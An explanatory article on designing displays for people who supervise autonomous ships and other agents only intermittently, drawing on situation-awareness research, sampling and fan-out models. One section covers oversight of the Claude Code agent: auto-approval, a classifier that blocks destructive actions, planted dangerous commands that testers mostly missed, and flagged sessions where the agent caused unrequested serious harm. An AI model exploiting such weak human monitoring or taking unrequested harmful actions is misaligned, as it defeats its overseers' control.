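# Designing agent transparency for supervisors who check on autonomous systems intermittently

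## Supervising a system that is not being watched

Agent transparency is a branch of interface design concerned with how a person comes to understand what an autonomous system is doing, why, and what will probably happen next. An agent is any system, such as a robot, a ship or a computer program, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step commands. Its supervisor is the person responsible for it, who can inspect, redirect or stop it. Supervisors often have other work and attend to the agent only part of the time, while it carries on without them. This intermittent supervision changes what a display has to do.

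Suppose one person in a shore centre is responsible for three uncrewed autonomous cargo ships. Ship A is crossing open sea with no traffic nearby, Ship B is following a coast among fishing boats, and Ship C is in a region where the satellite link is intermittent. The supervisor spends most of the shift preparing voyage plans and dealing with ports, and checks on the ships in between. At 2:00 all three are on course. The supervisor next checks the screens at 2:40, and has to work out what happened in those forty minutes, whether any of it matters, and whether it is safe to leave again.

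A working arrangement in Norway comes fairly close. Three ships there now sail without a chief engineer on board, and one chief engineer ashore oversees all of them, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Captains and navigators remain on board. The shore centre started with one ship in July 2025, moved to two per operator in October and began a three-ship trial in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The technician on the first three-ship shift praised the tools but added that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". On an uncrewed ship, the display has to provide whatever the supervisor would have learned from talking to the crew.

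There is little evidence that one person can supervise several autonomous vessels well. In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on hazard detection for autonomous ships, reported no known published demonstration of one operator doing so robustly in realistic conditions. The SEAMLESS project has since demonstrated fleet supervision in the Oslofjord, though SINTEF gives no figures on the supervisors' performance.

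In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that the code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument and that the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. Under the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (IMO, 2026), remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish awareness of the situation and take control. The code also calls for an effective watch and for operators who are always prepared to take over, so it is unclear how far a supervisor may turn to other work. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz describes a related danger, a capability gap,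 in which a company makes a person responsible without giving that person the information, time or means to act.

### Supervisory control, situation awareness and transparency

Engineers call the supervisor's job supervisory control. The person gives a computer goals and instructions, and the computer runs the physical process directly. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information". The supervisor of the three ships fits only the first half of that definition, because nobody is there to take in information between checks. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Absence removes most of the monitoring and weakens diagnosis and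 intervention, which both start from the information that monitoring supplies.

This knowledge is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. In the case of Ship B, a supervisor at the first level knows that a fishing boat lies off the port bow and knows its course and speed. At the second, the supervisor understands that the two courses converge and that the fishing boat has the duty to give way. At the third, the supervisor expects the fishing boat to hold its course and Ship B to turn in about six minutes. A supervisor who has only the first level can read every number on the screen and still not know whether to act. IMO adopted the same three parts in its definition of situational awareness for autonomous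 ships.

Endsley's model describes a person's knowledge, while transparency is a property of the interface. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, defines transparency as "the descriptive quality of an interface" that lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. Its SAT model sorts this information into status, reasoning and projection. The distinction between knowledge and transparency matters here because a display can be highly transparent while the person responsible is in another room and doesn't know what it shows.

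Chen and colleagues expected greater transparency to make people trust an unreliable agent less. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand, so that people accept its good decisions and override its bad ones. In their scheme, a person accepts an action either by approving it or by not overriding it. An absent supervisor therefore accepts every action, good or bad, and can start overriding the bad ones only after returning.

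### Three kinds of intermittence

Supervisors can be away from an agent for different reasons. The *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* from the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT), an American body that evaluates marine instruments, sorts operations by how closely they are supervised. In "attended" operation, watchkeepers follow the vehicle continuously. In "monitored" operation, the operator does other tasks, checks at regular intervals and relies partly on alarms. In "independent" operation, supervision is limited to periodic review, and a poor link or long distance may prevent anyone from stepping in quickly. For display design, it is more useful to sort operations by what determines when the supervisor sees the information, which can be the supervisor's own decision, a call from the agent, or the opening of a communication link.

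When the supervisor chooses when to check, as with Ship A, there may be nothing wrong. The display should show within seconds whether any ship needs a longer look, what has changed since the last check, and how soon the next check is due. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes one approach, used in a prototype shore centre from the European project MUNIN. One operator monitored six ships from a workstation that gave each ship a dashboard of nine panels. Each panel carried a green, yellow or red flag, for a total of 54 flags. Yellow called for attention and red for immediate action. These flags are quick to read, but they show only which side of a preset threshold a value is on. An engine temperature that has climbed for half an hour and is about to cross the limit gets the same flag as one that has not changed.

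The control system on Ship B may raise an alert at a moment the supervisor did not choose, perhaps during a telephone call. Checking all three ships in turn would waste time, because the supervisor needs to know which ship raised the alert, what is wrong, how long there is to respond, and what the ship will do if nobody responds. SINTEF describes how the screens in the SEAMLESS design normally show only the most critical information and switch to a full view of a ship in difficulty. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. The IMO code also calls for alerts that make the consequences of a situation clear, and for a way to group alerts by ship and delegate them.

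Ship C poses another problem, since neither the ship nor the supervisor can choose when to communicate. Whatever is on the screen is already minutes or hours old, and a command sent now may arrive later or never. The display therefore needs to show the age of its data, the ship's plan when the link dropped, and how the ship behaves on its own. It also has to help the supervisor give instructions that will remain valid until the next contact. One proposal, in the German shipping magazine Hansa (2021), is to run a copy of the ship's control system ashore. During an outage, the copy continues to show what the ship should be doing, and a virtual scene built from maps and land-based tracking data replaces the camera picture. The simulation diverges from reality after a while, and commands based on it do not reach the ship. The supervisor must be able to tell at a glance which parts of the picture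 the ship reported and which the copy calculated. Keeping a watchkeeper at the desk all the time does not solve the communication problem, and under ACT's definitions an operation without constant telemetry cannot count as attended.

### Why people come back out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when automation has been doing the work and they lack the current knowledge needed to step in. This happens partly because they were absent. The supervisor of Ship B, for example, did not see the fishing boats gather, so they see the resulting situation without knowing how it developed. But people can also fall out of the loop while at their posts.

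*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) reconstructs the cruise ship *Viking Sky*'s loss of propulsion on 23 March 2019 from an interim accident report and other accounts. Between five and nine that morning, the ship's four diesel generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard, the automation shut the generators down to protect them. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the engines. The crew were on board, close to the machinery, and saw every alarm, so they had perception, the first level of Endsley's model of situation awareness. But Porathe suggests they presumably did not realise the warnings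 could end in a sudden shutdown.

Operators ashore lack "ship sense", the feel for a vessel that ship handlers get from its motion, its sounds and the view from the bridge. Man and colleagues put four master mariners and a ship's engineer through five scenarios in the MUNIN prototype over two days. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Another remarked, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Badly set thresholds delayed some alarms, and participants complained that they did not have enough time to react. With five participants and a prototype, the study cannot establish how often such failures happen, but it shows several ways they can. Porathe adds a slower one, in which operators who seldom need to intervene lose the skill to do so.

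How long a supervisor needs to get back into the loop depends on how complex the situation is and how far out of the loop they are. Porathe thinks someone who has been busy with another vessel is more likely to need minutes than seconds. A survey about conventional merchant ships, cited in *Foundation models on the bridge*, also put recovery time in the order of minutes, including the walk to the controls. It put the time available in hazardous situations at several minutes too, with wide variation. If both estimates are right, there is often little or no margin. This is why Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, require an interface that leaves the human enough time to gain awareness before acting.

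A controlled experiment by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024), reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, is more directly relevant to the three-ship case. Gamers and trained navigators supervised one or three simulated vessels, monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene in an incident. They performed worse with three vessels, with only 20 seconds to act, and without decision support. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Because participants were monitoring until the incident began, the experiment did not test the effects of having to walk back to the desk or having missed forty minutes of events. A supervisor returning from other work would probably do worse.

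### How researchers measure the loss

Four measures recur in this literature:

- SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique: researchers freeze the simulation and ask the participant questions about the situation.
- SART, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique: participants rate their own awareness.
- NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index: participants rate the workload they experienced, on scales such as mental demand, time pressure and effort.
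- Resumption lag: the time between returning to a task and acting on it correctly.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how performance scores and measures of the first three kinds change as automation takes over more of a task. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysis divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when automation does more within a stage or extends to a later one. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, and averaged it across experiments.

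| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine work and somewhat lower workload, but with poorer awareness and worse performance once the person had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The evidence is weaker for workload, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and for awareness, where it narrowly reached it. Five experiments showed a loss of awareness, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. Tau measures only how consistently the rankings agree, so the table doesn't show how large the losses were.

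The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with averages of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The results for the individual experiments suggest that the second figure depends on only two of them. The proposed explanation is that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves. The researchers advised that people keep some part in deciding and acting if failures are a serious concern. A supervisor who is away cannot do this, since all three ships choose and carry out their own actions, so the display has to make up for the missing involvement.

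Researchers dispute whether the effect holds for skilled people doing complex work. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions on expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-offs. Defenders of the lumberjack model published a five-point critique of that study. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and remained sceptical. It is prudent to design a shore centre as if the effect were real, because a needless safeguard does much less harm than a supervisor who cannot take over.

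In lecture slides for NASA, the psychologist Christopher Wickens names transparency as the remedy, arguing that it supports situation awareness and so makes the failures less severe. The meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays had reduced the trade-off, but it included too few experiments to rule out such an effect.

### The attention that an explanation costs

Transparency also takes up supervisors' time, which automation was supposed to save. While a supervisor reads why each ship did what it did, they are not preparing voyage plans. Chen and colleagues reasoned in 2014 that workload should rise with the amount of information on a display because there is more to read and process, but they did not test this. They thought the machine could take back some of the work, for instance by calculating a plan's chance of success for the operator, and that combined graphical displays might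 reduce the workload further.

A supervisor who has *n* ships and reads about each for *r* minutes every *T* minutes spends a share *nr*/*T* of the working day reading. With three ships, two minutes per reading and a check every twenty minutes, that share is 30 per cent, not counting the time lost in switching between tasks. Cutting each reading to twenty seconds lowers it to 5 per cent. Keeping the two-minute readings but checking once an hour lowers it to 10 per cent, though each ship then sails unwatched for most of the hour.

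A status report can also be too short. A supervisor can read a green flag in about a second, but it gives them no grounds for doubting it. An explanation could provide those grounds, for example by reporting that Ship B's radar has lost small targets in heavy rain and that the ship has slowed down as a result. However, the explanation takes longer to absorb, and on most visits it will turn out not to have mattered. The supervisor cannot know beforehand which visits those are. Christopher Miller's remedy, displaced transparency, is to do much of the explaining before or after the work, when the supervisor has time to take it in.

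## How often supervisors look and what they miss

A supervisor who leaves the three ships alone for longer gets more voyage planning done but notices any problem later. Researchers have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, when supervisors monitored rows of dials instead of autonomous systems.

### How people divide their looks

The psychologist John Senders treated a person watching instruments as a device that samples signals. To predict how often each instrument needs a look, he borrowed the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from communication engineering. Under the theorem, reconstructing a signal with bandwidth *W*, the highest frequency it contains, takes at least 2*W* readings per second. If an engine temperature never swings faster than one full cycle an hour, a reading every half-hour is enough. An observer who can also read how fast the value is changing needs only *W* readings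 per second, so with a trend arrow beside the temperature, one reading an hour would in theory be enough.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts how Senders tested the idea. Five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44*W* times per second, close to the prediction. Five other students watched six dials, some of them very slow, and looked at each one about 0.18 + 0.61*W* times per second. By that formula, the slowest dial gets about three times as many looks as the theorem requires, and the fastest gets half as many. One explanation is that people forget where the slow pointers were and go back to check.

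Senders could not record eye movements and pointer positions together. Eisma and colleagues did so with 86 students, each of whom watched six dials in seven 90-second videos. The overall pattern closely matched the earlier six-dial result, but the students did not look on a fixed schedule. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast-moving pointers also drew their attention. Pointers can guide attention this way only when the dials are in view. A supervisor with a voyage plan on the screen can't see any pointers moving, and has to decide when to check each ship based on what it was doing at the last check.

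Even with every dial in front of them, the students responded in time to only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31 per cent, against at least 47 per cent on each of the others. The task was far more hectic than work in a shore centre, with roughly one crossing a second, so the percentages do not apply there. Still, the pattern suggests that a supervisor could be more likely to miss events on Ship A, which crosses an empty sea and gives the supervisor little reason to look.

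Senders's dials were all equally important, and ships are not. Wickens and others therefore developed a broader model called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common form of it is:

*P* = *s*·S − *ef*·Ef + *ex*·Ex + *v*·V

*P* is how strongly a display attracts the next look compared with the others. *S* is how much the display stands out, *Ef* is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, *Ex* (expectancy) is how often the person expects something new there, and *V* (value) is how serious it would be to miss it. The lowercase letters are weights that researchers set for the task, and some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. In the shore centre, Ship B has high expectancy because fishing boats keep crossing its path. Ship C may have low expectancy and high value, since little happens for hours but a missed problem could be impossible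 to fix by the next contact.

Ideally, a supervisor's attention would follow expectancy and value alone. Salience and effort can divert it, and a designer controls both. In the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, rearranging the dials changed how people looked. With the fastest dials in the middle of the screen, the slope of looks against bandwidth was 1.00*W*, and the students caught 53 per cent of crossings. In the layout that demanded the most eye movement, the slope was 0.44*W* and they caught 48 per cent. Putting a ship's status two menus down has the same kind of effect.

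Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend using models like SEEV to narrow down possible layouts before anyone builds them. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) put SEEV into MIDAS, NASA's software for simulating human operators, to predict where a person will look. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended it to predict whether pilots notice unexpected events, and checked the predictions against miss rates from 25 studies. This work covers how people's eyes move around a workspace, but a shore supervisor first has to break off another job. A companion model of task switching replaces expectancy with how interesting each task is. In that model, an absorbing voyage plan delays the next check whatever the ships are doing.

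### How long to wait before looking again

These models describe what people do, whereas *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding how long they should wait between looks to get the highest payoff. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. The procedure uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before anyone has it. The analyst lists what a look might reveal and how likely each finding is, works out the best response to each, and averages the payoffs according to those likelihoods. The look is worth taking if that average exceeds the expected payoff of continuing without looking by more than the cost of the look.

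A much simpler calculation than Sheridan's shows what drives the answer. Suppose a look at one ship costs *c*, problems start at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and each minute that a problem goes unnoticed costs *k*. If the supervisor looks every *T* minutes, a problem waits *T*/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

*c*/*T* + *λkT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λk*).

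In an invented example, each look takes two minutes, each ship develops a problem once every ten hours, and a minute of unnoticed trouble does as much harm as wasting six minutes of the supervisor's time. The best interval between looks is then √(2 × 2 × 600/6), or 20 minutes. If a better display cuts each look to half a minute, the best interval drops to 10 minutes. The supervisor then looks twice as often but spends half as much time looking in total.

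This calculation wrongly treats every minute of delay as equally bad. When a ship is drifting towards rocks, a ten-minute delay may do no harm, but one more minute may be enough to wreck it.

### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers approach the problem from the agent's side. Neglect time is how long an agent can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must work with it to bring it back. Together they give an estimate of how many agents one person can handle, called fan-out:

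fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one agent runs alone, the supervisor can attend to others one after another. The number of others the supervisor can attend to in that time is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Fan-out is that number plus one, to count the agent running alone. If a ship can sail for 30 minutes before it needs two minutes of attention (invented numbers again), fan-out is 30/2 + 1, or 16 ships.

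That figure is far too generous, because the formula assumes that each ship gets attention the moment it needs it. The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues corrected it by adding two kinds of waiting. A ship may wait in a queue while the supervisor deals with another one. It may also wait because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs help. Both waits lengthen the time that each ship takes up:

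fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting in the queue + waiting unnoticed) + 1

If a supervisor checks every 20 minutes, a ship whose trouble starts at a random moment waits 10 minutes on average before anyone notices. With one more minute in the queue, fan-out falls from 16 to 30/(2 + 1 + 10) + 1, or about 3.3. Almost all of the loss comes from the 10-minute delay in noticing. If the system could alert the supervisor within a minute, the estimate would rise to 8.5, although the queue would lengthen as the company added ships.

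Even the corrected version gives only an upper limit. It allows the supervisor no time for ports and voyage plans. It also uses averages, so an arrangement can pass when most ships get help promptly but one gets it too late.

A series of studies with military drone operators shows that interaction time depends heavily on the display. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) began with five experienced operators who checked 13 health readings per drone against a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, so checking five would have taken 25. Later versions of the display marked faults in orange and red and could plot how a reading had changed over time. The researchers concluded that, with moderate automation, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but could control the mission and cameras of only three.

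Published limits on how many systems one person can supervise vary a good deal. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, cite an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirected missiles in flight, and give the limit as 16 missiles. Porat and colleagues cite the same experiment for a limit of 12. Neither number is much help in setting a limit for ships, because a missile in flight and a cargo vessel among fishing boats need very different amounts of attention.

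### What a twenty-minute interval misses

For a ship, the useful measure is how often help arrives too late. In an invented example, a supervisor checks each ship every 20 minutes, and a problem must be dealt with within 12 minutes of starting. The supervisor needs 2 minutes to understand the problem, so they must find it within 10. If problems start at random times, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, so the supervisor finds half of the problems too late.

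In general, with *T* minutes between checks, *D* minutes to deal with a problem and *u* minutes to understand it, the share caught too late is

1 − (*D* − *u*)/*T*

or zero if *T* is no longer than *D* − *u*. Now add an alarm that catches 90 percent of problems in time. The other 10 percent wait for the next check, half of them for too long, and the late share falls to 5 percent.

A display can change every quantity in this calculation, but the benefits are unequal:

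| What the display changes | New value | Share caught too late |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 50% |
| It explains a problem faster | Understanding takes 30 seconds | 42.5% |
| It reveals trouble earlier, for instance by showing a trend | 18 minutes to deal with a problem | 20% |
| It makes routine checks quick enough to do more often | A check every 10 minutes | 0% |
| It adds the alarm | 90% caught in time | 5% |

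Explaining a problem faster helps least here, because most of the lost time passes before the supervisor knows there is a problem. Checking each of three ships every 10 minutes removes the late cases, but it would take 60 per cent of the supervisor's time if each check took two minutes, and 15 per cent if each took half a minute. So making it quicker to confirm that all is well matters more than speeding up the difficult checks.

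Most of the assumptions behind this calculation make the result look too favourable. The calculation assumes that a check always reveals a problem, that only one ship is in trouble at a time, and that the 12 minutes include the time needed to carry out the remedy. If another ship takes up the supervisor's first two minutes, the time left to find the problem falls from 10 minutes to 8, and the share of problems found too late rises to 60 per cent. The alarm figure also assumes that the supervisor responds to every alarm, which is less likely if false alarms are frequent.

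It is also generous to assume that supervisors check at regular intervals, since telephone calls can delay them. Suppose the gaps between checks alternate between 5 and 35 minutes. The average is still 20 minutes, but most problems now start during the long gaps, and 62.5 per cent of all problems are noticed too late. The uneven gaps would not be visible in a log that showed only an average of three checks an hour. A display could reveal them by showing how long ago the supervisor last looked at each ship.

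### Looking away from an automated car

Unlike the shore supervisor of Ship A, the driver of a partially automated car is expected to watch continuously. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 papers, covering 1,482 participants, that compared this kind of driving with manual driving.

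Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, by about half a standard deviation (0.513, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.294 to 0.733). The effect did not differ reliably between simulators and real roads. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which a person supervising a car might have good reason to check, but glances elsewhere off the road also increased, by 0.395. In one study, off-road glances grew longer over a 40-minute drive with automation but not during manual driving.

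The evidence that drivers take up other tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. The overall effect was 0.281, but it came mainly from three simulator samples. On real roads the effect was 0.109, too small to distinguish from zero, and there were signs that journals had favoured positive results. But in most of the road studies, researchers monitored the drivers or restricted phone use, which may have made drivers less likely to take up other tasks. In two studies, only drivers with experience of automation spent more time on other tasks while it was on.

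Mental workload was about the same in both kinds of driving, with a difference of 0.039, so supervising the car did not free up drivers' attention. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around to avoid boredom, though the studies they combined do not establish the cause. The sizes of these effects do not transfer to shipping, because a glance away from the road lasts seconds, while an absence from a ship's display may last half an hour. But the tendency to look away matters for any rule that calls for an effective watch. People told to supervise continuously will do some of it intermittently, and a display designed for continuous viewing will not suit them.

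### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Software agents leave more records of supervision than any laboratory could produce. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes an instruction and then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before acting unless the user switched that off.

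Users usually have little time to step away while an agent works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches are more like the three-ship case. The 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Agents can also take many actions in shorter stretches. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, each instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

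Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who stop approving steps can only halt a bad one by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if they watched no more closely than before.

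Users accepted 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so approval had become close to automatic. But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. This suggests that people exercise judgement when a question is substantial enough to merit it and does not come up dozens of times a day.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. An automated classifier now examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user, who now answers occasional requests instead of checking every action. After three blocks in a row,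 or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

None of these usage figures measures how well people supervise. Users who approved 97 per cent of commands may have rejected exactly the dangerous ones, or they may have rejected 3 per cent at random. The records do not show which, because nobody knows how many of the commands deserved rejection. The length of a 45-minute run does not show whether the user was reading along or away. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but not how often someone should have interrupted and didn't. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot measure real-world outcomes, such as whether people went on to use the code. Now that automatic approval is the default, its use no longer shows that a person chose to trust the agent.

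To measure how often people miss problems, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than real users. The comparison also comes from the company that sells the product. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain by low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

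Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automatic ones. However, users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task, so this difference is weaker evidence than the planted commands.

The planted commands also test an assumption behind the three-ship alarm's late share of 5 per cent, which is that the supervisor spots the problems the alarm misses as reliably as any others. The testers caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (15 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5 per cent). If supervisors at sea are also worse at spotting what the alarm misses, some of those problems will get past the next routine check too, and the late share will be between 5 and 10 per cent.

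## What to show: status, reasoning and projection

In a half-minute check of Ship B, a supervisor can read about a hundred words or take in one well-drawn picture. The ship's computers hold far more, including positions, engine readings, radar tracks, the planned route and a forecast for each leg. The SAT model helps designers sort this material before they decide what belongs on the first screen.

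### The three levels

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, progress and proposed actions. For Ship B, these are its position and speed, the port it is heading for, and its plan to turn to starboard in six minutes. The turn belongs here, although it is in the future, because it is part of the plan.

Level 2 gives the agent's reasons. Chen and colleagues include the constraints on its choices, the risks, the trade-offs between alternatives, and affordances, which are features of the surroundings that make an action possible or easier. For example, Ship B is turning because a fishing boat has failed to give way, and it is turning to starboard because the water is deep on that side and there is a shoal to port.

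Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. Ship B might predict that it will clear the fishing boat by 400 metres and reach port four minutes late, with less confidence than usual because heavy rain hides small boats from its radar.

Two of the model's three main sources are Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which supplied its structure, and the belief-desire-intention model, which computer scientists use to build software agents. That model describes an agent by what it takes to be true (beliefs), which outcomes it is pursuing (desires) and which actions it has committed to (intentions). *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) places desires and intentions at level 1 and beliefs at level 2. Separating them helps a supervisor to find a fault.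 If Ship B fails to turn, it may have missed the fishing boat, or detected it and planned badly. Reporting the boat to the ship would correct the first fault, but the second needs a new route.

The remaining source is the engineer John Lee's account of three things people need to know about automation to trust it appropriately: its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built the system for, process is how it works and whether that method suits the task, and performance is how reliable, predictable and capable it is. A supervisor who knows that Ship C reliably avoids collisions in open water (performance) might also need to know that its designers never intended it for ice (purpose).

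Endsley's levels build on one another, since nobody can understand a hazard they have not perceived. According to Chen and colleagues, transparency need not work that way, and when time is short the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough for a decision. With twenty seconds left, a supervisor who reads that Ship B is turning to starboard and will clear the boat by 400 metres can let the turn go ahead without studying the reasons. This works only if the prediction is sound, and the predicted clearance will look just as good if the ship has missed a second boat. A list of the boats the ship took into account would expose the mistake, so it should be no more than one click away.

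### Adding the supervisor to the model

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to people and agents who work as a team. Transparency is now two-way, so the person and the agent share their goals, reasoning and projections with each other, and both keep track of who is responsible for which task. For instance, if the agent is planning around a constraint that no longer matters, the person can tell it to ignore the constraint.

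When the supervisor is often away, the agent also needs information about whether the supervisor is available. A ship that needs approval within ten minutes should behave differently depending on whether its supervisor is at the desk, busy with another ship or out of the room. The 2018 paper does not cover this case, and its two-way controls were still a plan for future experiments.

The extended model also describes how the levels affect one another. A new plan changes which constraints matter, and a change in reasoning changes the forecast. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle heading for a road sign gets stuck in mud. Because its progress no longer matches its prediction, it adopts the new goal of getting out, which requires new reasoning and projections. A display therefore has to update all three levels together. If Ship B has changed its route but the screen still shows the arrival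 time for the old route, a supervisor who looks for ten seconds is unlikely to notice the mismatch.

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a different scheme in 2013, the year before the SAT model appeared. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, describe its six parts, which they call models. Most of them have a rough counterpart in SAT:

| Lyons's model | What the robot's interface should convey | Nearest part of SAT |
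|---|---|---|
| Intention | The robot's purpose and its intentions towards people | Level 1 |
| Task | Goals, current step, progress, capabilities and errors | Mostly level 1 |
| Analysis | The logic behind its decisions | Level 2 |
| Environment | Weather, terrain and threats | Level 2 |
| Teamwork | How the person and the robot currently divide the work | The 2018 extension |
| Human state | The person's workload, stress and performance | No direct counterpart |

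Lyons's scheme included the person from the start, but none of its six parts deals mainly with prediction, so SAT is the better guide to laying out each ship's panel. Lyons's teamwork model is useful for a part of the screen not tied to any one ship, such as a line showing which ships another shore crew has taken over.

### What a returning supervisor also needs

Neither scheme distinguishes between a supervisor who has just come back and one who has been watching all along. Someone who returns at 2:40 to find Ship B moving at eight knots did not see it slow down, so they need extra information at every level.

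At the status level, supervisors who check intermittently need to see the age of the data and the ship's progress against its plan. A position on a map looks the same whether it is ten seconds or ten minutes old. It also doesn't show that the ship is three miles behind its plan, whereas someone watching continuously would have seen it fall behind.

How an agent words the age of its data matters. In a convoy simulation that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes and gave reasons such as dense fog ahead. When the message also included the age of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", participants with little other information about the route performed worse than with the reason alone. The researchers suspect that the time was ambiguous, and a reader could easily think the fog was an hour away. "Fog reported at 1:40, one hour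 ago" would avoid that reading.

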